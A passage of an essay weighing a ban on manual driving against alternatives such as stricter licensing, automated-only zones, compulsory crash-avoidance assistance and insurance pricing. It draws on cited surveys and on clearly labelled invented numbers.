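Their main support is a comparison with compulsory vaccination, which they find harder to justify than a ban on manual driving. A vaccine enters a person's body and carries a small risk of its own, different in kind from the risk of the disease. An automated car does neither and only reduces a risk that people already face on the road. But the comparison overlooks that a ban would also take away driving itself, which people are more likely to miss than being unvaccinated.

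Vaccination protects a population best when nearly everyone takes part, and Bhargava and Berkey expect the same of automated cars, which could coordinate with one another. They cite estimates that automated cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 per cent and 21,700 at 90 per cent. Each ten percentage points between 50 and 90 per cent would therefore save an average of about 3,000 lives a year, compared with 1,100 for the first ten. If that is right, each person who refuses does more harm as refusal becomes rarer, and a government would gain most from compulsion when only a small minority still refused. That minority would probably include the people who care most about driving and those who can't afford to stop.

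Political resistance could determine whether people may still drive themselves before philosophers settle whether doing so is wrong. UnHerd (2019) compares driving with gun ownership in America, which has persisted despite many avoidable deaths, but notes that no constitutional amendment protects driving. It expects governments to phase in any ban.

### Two drivers under one ban

Laws have to be simple enough for the police and courts to apply, so a ban would treat very different drivers alike, such as an average driver in a city and a careful driver on a nearly empty rural road. All the numbers in the table are invented, and "others" means anyone except the driver.

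| | Average driver in the city | Careful driver in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries to others per billion km, driving by hand | 40 | 2 |
| The same with an automated car | 8 | 1 |
| Added by driving by hand | 32 | 1 |
| Distance driven in a year | 10,000 km | 20,000 km |
| Added chance of seriously injuring someone in a year | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Extra cost of the automated car per year | €300 | €3,000 |
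| Extra cost for each serious injury prevented | about €940,000 | €150 million |

About two-fifths of American road deaths happen on country roads. But a careful driver on an empty road is more likely to hurt herself than anyone else, and the argument for a ban concerns the danger to others. She also pays more to comply, because in this example she has to replace a car that still works, while the city driver can share automated taxis.

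Sparrow and Howard's argument implies that both drivers act wrongly, since each adds some avoidable risk to third parties. Bhargava and Berkey would let the rural driver continue, because €3,000 a year is more than a modest cost for most people. The city driver doesn't have that excuse, and would need to value driving very highly to justify a one in 3,125 chance each year of seriously injuring somebody who would otherwise have been unhurt.

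If the rural driver's extra cost also fell to €300, preventing one serious injury by making drivers like her switch would still cost €15 million, about 16 times as much as in the city. But she is 100 per cent more dangerous than the automated car, far above Bhargava and Berkey's threshold of 5 or 10 per cent, so she should stop driving if that percentage is the right measure. The amount of harm she adds seems a better measure, because injured people care how many injuries there are, not how each driver compares with a machine. That amount is so small that her enjoyment of the drive, or her distrust of the machine, could reasonably outweigh it.

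A cyclist she overtakes might object to this. The total risk she poses is low partly because she meets so few people, but the danger to him as she passes may be much the same as in town. He can fairly ask her to be as careful as any city driver. He has a weaker case for demanding that she never drive, since he meets only one car an hour and she drives carefully.

She may also drive into town on Saturdays, where her position is much the same as the city driver's, except that she takes greater care. The moral argument can therefore lead to different answers for the same driver on different roads. In this example, a ban on only the city driver would prevent 94 per cent of the injuries that a ban on both would prevent.

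## What lies between a ban on manual driving and a free choice?

A government could ban manual driving in cities but allow it in rural areas, or allow it everywhere and make cars harder to crash. The table lists the main options and the maximum number of American road deaths each could affect, based on the 39,254 deaths in 2024. The numbers overlap because a death involving a drunk driver in a city can count in every row.

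| Measure | Deaths it could affect | What drivers lose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter licensing and retesting | Mainly the 11,800 or so involving a driver over the alcohol limit | A few hours, or their licence | Drivers, through test fees and, if they fail, fares |
| Automated-only lanes or districts | Some of the 23,000 or so in urban areas | Driving in those places | Owners of older cars who need to go there |
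| Manual driving on country roads only | The same 23,000 | Driving in town | Most owners of older cars |
| Manual driving on private tracks only | Nearly all | Driving as a means of transport | Everyone who must replace a car, and enthusiasts who hire a track |
| Compulsory assistance that prevents crashes | About 13,000, on an older estimate | Control for a few seconds, rarely | Buyers of new cars |

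### Stricter licensing

The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* favours stricter licensing without a ban. Some American courts let repeat drunk drivers keep their licences because the drivers couldn't otherwise get to work or look after their children. Officials are lenient with unsafe elderly drivers for similar reasons. If automated cars could carry these people, the authorities could take away their licences without stranding them, and good drivers could keep driving.

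This restricts the people who cause the most danger, but courts can act only against drivers the police have caught. Retesting everyone would find some of the dangerous drivers the police miss. The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, a list of demands from driving enthusiasts, calls periodic retesting "essential". A test can reveal poor eyesight or forgotten rules. It is less likely to catch people who drink or speed, since they can turn up sober and drive slowly for the examiner. Retesting Britain's 40 million licence holders every ten years would require four million extra tests a year.

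Retesting only older drivers would be cheaper, but it fits the moral argument against manual driving less well. That argument concerns danger to others, and much of the benefit of retesting older drivers would go to the drivers themselves, because older people are more likely to die in a crash.

### Restricting where people drive

The R Street Institute suggests that cities begin with tolls on human-driven cars in congested areas and later reserve some roads for automated ones. Drivers could park at the edge and take an automated taxi, or let their own car drive if it has a suitable system. In his essay *Driving in the Networked Age*, from about 2015, the technology investor Reid Hoffman proposes driverless-only streets and city centres. He would keep manual driving for racetracks, large recreational areas and very remote public roads.

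Hoffman feared that mixing automated and human-driven cars would cause more crashes, because people act unpredictably around driverless vehicles. Waymo's low injury rate in ordinary traffic has since weakened that argument. Separating the two could still prevent many of the remaining crashes, such as when a human driver rear-ends a Waymo. Hoffman also expected automated cars to travel so close together that a motorway could carry six or eight times as many, which would be impossible with human drivers among them.

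Reserving a motorway lane for automated cars too early would cause traffic jams for everyone else. If 10 per cent of cars are automated, reserving one lane of three gives a tenth of the cars a third of the road. An automated-only city centre would be easier to justify where there are good trams and buses, but it would not reduce deaths on rural roads.

A government could also restrict manual driving by time. It might open a mountain road to manual drivers on Sunday mornings and send automated traffic another way. Most of the people on the road would then have chosen the risk, although residents and cyclists would not have.

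### Letting the car prevent the crash

Compulsory assistance would leave people at the wheel and overrule them only when a crash was imminent, like the "guardian angel" system that Maurer and colleagues tested. The R Street Institute cites an IIHS estimate that the crash-avoidance systems of several years ago could prevent one in three fatal crashes. If the same share of deaths had been prevented in 2024, about 13,000 lives would have been saved. NHTSA's estimate for compulsory emergency braking is much lower, at least 360 lives a year, partly because most new cars already had some form of it. Nobody has measured how many lives would be saved by a system that could overrule the driver by both braking and steering.

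Its designers would have to decide how early it should act. If it waits until a crash is almost certain, it will rarely interfere by mistake but will often be too late. If it acts sooner, it will prevent more crashes but also block more manoeuvres that would have been fine.

Even so, this measure takes away much less than a ban, and it might remove much of the reason for one. According to *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, an ethics paper, manual driving is probably not wrong in itself, and if it is wrong, it is only because less harmful alternatives exist. That objection weakens as assistance makes human drivers safer.

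Many people also seem to want it. In Bitkom's *Die Hälfte der Deutschen sagt dem autonomen Fahren eine große Zukunft voraus* (2025), a survey of 1,004 people for Germany's digital industry association, 76 per cent wanted AI to take control in an emergency to avoid a crash, and 57 per cent wanted it to intervene when someone drives too fast or too riskily. By contrast, in a survey acatech commissioned in February 2026, 79 per cent of Germans had reservations about riding in a fully self-driving car. The Drive's enthusiasts also support automation that keeps drivers from making mistakes, though people who want such a system may not want the law to require it.

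### Müller and Gogoll's compromise

Müller and Gogoll would ban manually driven cars only from "regular traffic", and *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* ends by proposing a way to reconcile the ban with people's fondness for driving. Their objection to uncompensated risk doesn't justify banning manual driving on a closed track, where everyone has agreed to the risk, and it only weakly supports banning it on ordinary roads in a car that stops its driver from causing crashes.

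Confining manual driving to tracks would save nearly as many lives as a complete ban. Driver assistance would let someone keep enjoying her drive to work, if engineers can make it reliable enough. Müller and Gogoll leave aside whether people should always be able to take control in an emergency. A government would have to decide this before banning manual driving.

### How long would a rule for new cars take?

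Bhargava and Berkey would ban only the sale of new manual cars, so the speed of the change would depend on how quickly people replace their cars. Hoffman estimated that this would take about 20 years, based on two billion cars worldwide and 100 million new ones a year. In round figures for the mid-2020s, Americans have 290 million cars and light trucks and buy 16 million new ones a year, which gives 18 years. The European Union has about 250 million cars and adds 11 million new ones a year, which gives 23 years.

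This simple division assumes that the oldest cars always leave the road first, but people write off some new cars and look after some old ones. At the other extreme, every American car would have the same 5.5 per cent chance of leaving the road each year, whatever its age. The share of manual cars left after *t* years would then be 0.945^*t*. The real pace should fall between the two. The table combines both calculations with the estimates of lives saved that Bhargava and Berkey cite.

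| Share of US cars that are automated | Lives saved per year | Years, if the oldest cars go first | Years, if cars of every age are equally likely to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 9,600 | 9 | 12 |
| 90% | 21,700 | 16 | 41 |

A rule that began in 2035 would therefore reach 90 per cent of American cars between 2051 and 2076. Its effect on traffic would come somewhat sooner, because people drive new cars more than old ones.

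Buyers could also delay it. In DAT (2026), a German survey of the car market, 76 per cent of respondents said they would keep their current car longer to see how electric cars and related policies develop. People who want to keep driving manually would have a stronger reason to wait. If American sales fell by a quarter, the 18 years would become 24.

### What people want

Recent polls have asked about banning driverless cars rather than manual driving. On 29 January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads", and 62 per cent said they should not, while 20 per cent said they should. The Argument asked Americans in September 2025 whether their city or town "should allow or ban self-driving cars". A ban was chosen by 41 per cent, and 28 per cent chose to allow them.

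The closest thing to a poll on banning manual driving is an old internet survey that Entrepreneur's *Poll* calls unscientific. In it, 27 per cent supported laws restricting human-driven cars and 71 per cent did not. In a 2018 Cox Automotive survey, reported in Slashdot's *Sentimental Humans Launch A Movement to Save (Human) Driving*, 84 per cent said people should have the option to drive themselves even in an autonomous vehicle.

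Newer surveys suggest this hasn't changed much. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that three in four of the 8,567 Americans surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car wanted this about as often as those who had not. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 73 per cent would prefer to own a car they drive themselves, while 19 per cent would own or lease a driverless one.

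Enjoyment explains only part of this. In Bitkom's *Schneller ans Ziel, weniger Fahrspaß* (2025), 38 per cent of Germans named losing the fun of driving as a drawback of self-driving vehicles, while 73 per cent named legal uncertainty. In Britain, YouGov (2025) asked 4,087 adults on 19 May 2025 how they would generally prefer to make typical car journeys. Of these, 51 per cent wanted to drive, 40 per cent wanted another person to drive them, and only 3 per cent chose a driverless car.

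Any restriction on manual driving assumes that driverless cars are safer, and most people also reject that premise. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 Americans in May, 72 per cent thought a car they drove themselves was currently safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 8 per cent thought the opposite. More experience with driverless cars might change this view, but the prospect of a ban could delay that experience. The Argument reports that some people resist Waymo because they fear driverless cars will go straight from "permitted" to "required". If that fear is common, a credible promise not to ban manual driving could bring safer cars onto the road sooner.

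### Half price for automated miles

Manual driving could also become rare without a law, most obviously through insurance. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners half the usual rate for every mile driven with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. Lemonade identifies those miles from data the car sends. The offer started in Arizona, with Oregon to follow in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026).

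As NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) explains, customers on these policies pay a monthly base rate plus a few cents per mile. With the discount, the bill is

monthly premium = base rate + rate per mile × (manual miles + ½ × FSD miles).

Suppose the base rate is $40, the rate per mile is six cents, and a woman drives 1,000 miles a month. She pays $100 if she drives all of them by hand, and $76 if FSD drives 800 of them. Her bill falls by 24 per cent because the discount doesn't apply to the base rate. FSD costs $99 a month, according to InsideEVs. At these invented insurance rates, FSD would have to drive 3,300 miles a month for the discount to cover the subscription. Tesla's own insurance offers a smaller FSD discount, up to 10 per cent in Electrek's comparison. So far, insurance gives drivers little financial reason to stop driving by hand.

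FSD is also Level 2 driver assistance, despite its name and the "Autonomous Car" label on the policy. The discount is for driving that a person supervises, so it isn't yet a price for automated driving. Lemonade bases the discount on Tesla's data, which Lemonade says show that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones. But if owners mostly use FSD on easy roads, they could have half as many crashes per mile with it even if the system prevented none.

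A system that needs no supervision could produce a much larger gap. An insurer could charge very little for miles with a claims record like the one in Waymo's study with Swiss Re. If the manufacturer were liable for crashes in automated mode, the owner might pay for that cover through the price of the car rather than per mile.

Cheap automated driving doesn't by itself make manual driving more expensive. A human driver's insurance premium might fall, because the automated cars around her would avoid some of the crashes her mistakes would otherwise cause. But the lawsuits Sparrow and Howard expect against manual drivers would raise premiums, and a change in who still drives could raise them too.

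Suppose an insurer has 80 careful drivers who each cost it $500 a year in claims and 20 careless ones who each cost $1,500. If it can't tell them apart, it must charge everyone $700 to cover the claims. When 60 of the careful drivers switch to automated cars, the average cost of the remaining 40 rises to $1,000. A careful driver who still drives manually then pays 43 per cent more, although she is no more dangerous than before.

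### Steering wheels that few people buy

Carmakers have good commercial reasons to keep manual controls while most customers want to drive. The American vehicles without a steering wheel that regulators are now arguing about are taxis. Private cars could also lose their manual controls if demand shrank, because the fixed cost of developing the controls would be spread over fewer buyers and could make them unaffordable. Suppose a manufacturer spends €200 million a year to design, test and get approval for a version with manual controls. That is €200 per car with a million buyers, but €10,000 per car with 20,000 buyers.

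The Drive's enthusiasts want a steering wheel in every vehicle. That rule would keep manual controls available to them, but it would also make a blind owner pay for controls she can't use. Requiring large manufacturers to offer at least one model with manual controls would cost other people less.

Lost skill could add to the expense of manual driving. In YouGov's American survey, 50 per cent expected driverless cars to worsen people's driving skill and 11 per cent expected them to improve it. People who drive manually only twice a month may crash more often on those trips, which would lead their insurers to charge more per manual mile. They might then drive manually even less.

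### When does a price become compulsion?

The Ethics Commission did not say at what point such pressures add up to the practical inescapability that rule 6 warns of. One way to apply its idea of "serious alternatives" is to ask what a person needs in order to drive manually. She needs a car with controls, a licence, insurance she can afford and a road where manual driving is allowed. She needs all four, so manual driving could become impossible for her even if insurance were cheap.

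Defenders of high insurance prices can reply that people who endanger others should pay for the risk. If a driver chooses the riskier way to travel, it's hard to see why her neighbours should subsidise her. Present prices may even be too low, because liability policies often have payout limits, which may not cover the full cost of a serious injury.

The two invented drivers from the discussion of a ban can be used to estimate roughly what a fair charge might be. If a serious injury counts as a loss of €1 million, the city driver, whose added risk is 1 in 3,125 a year, would pay €320 a year, and the careful country driver, whose added risk is 1 in 50,000, would pay €20. Neither charge would force many people to stop driving.

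If the country driver's premium instead rose by €3,000, almost none of the increase would reflect the danger she causes. It might come from the careless drivers left in her insurer's pool, or from the cost of keeping a rare product on sale. The argument from fairness doesn't justify charging her for either, and this seems the best place to draw the line for rule 6. Pressure becomes objectionable when it takes driving away from people for reasons that have little to do with the risk they impose. A government could respond by requiring insurers to offer manual cover at a price tied to that risk, or by supporting driving schools.

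Charging each driver for her own risk reduces her privacy, because the insurer must know how, where and when she drives. A flat rate for manual miles would protect her privacy but overcharge her if she is careful.

Prices also affect people unequally. Among Germans with a car in the household, 40 per cent told Bitkom they would give it up if driving became much more expensive, compared with 16 per cent if their city centre banned cars. A charge of €320 may stop a cleaner on night shifts from driving by hand but not affect a surgeon's choice, even if they are equally dangerous drivers. If the state collected the charge as a tax, it could share the money equally among all residents. Drivers would still pay more for driving by hand, but poorer people would be less likely to end up worse off.

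### People who would gain a choice

Automated cars add an option for people who can't drive. The R Street Institute responds to the fear that a ban on manual driving would make people dependent on the state by arguing that what matters is being able to move and act without permission, whether a person or the car does the driving.

The public is more likely to support automated vehicles after hearing how they could help people with limited mobility. In *Advancing Transportation Equity and Safety Through Autonomous Vehicles*, 26 per cent of American adults supported the vehicles at first. Support rose to 50 per cent after a description of how they could serve older adults, and to 54 per cent after one about people with impaired vision. The descriptions may have encouraged favourable answers, but the increases are large.

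Older people are less keen on driverless cars than younger people. In YouGov's American survey, 55 per cent of those aged 65 and over were not at all enthusiastic about them, compared with 22 per cent of those under 30. Batur and Pendyala found that only 1.1 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over had ridden in one, compared with 12.8 per cent of those aged 25 to 44. Among the poorest group, 3.4 per cent had ridden in one, compared with 12.6 per cent of the richest.

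Removing the driver does not help every disabled passenger. A taxi driver can fold a wheelchair, lower a ramp or walk someone to a hospital entrance, and 49 per cent of Americans in the YouGov survey named the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. Some disabled people already drive adapted cars, and a ban on manual driving would take away that independence.

The order in which governments act therefore matters a great deal to these groups. An elderly man in Phoenix who fails a retest can call a driverless taxi that evening, but in a village without driverless taxis, failing would leave him at home.
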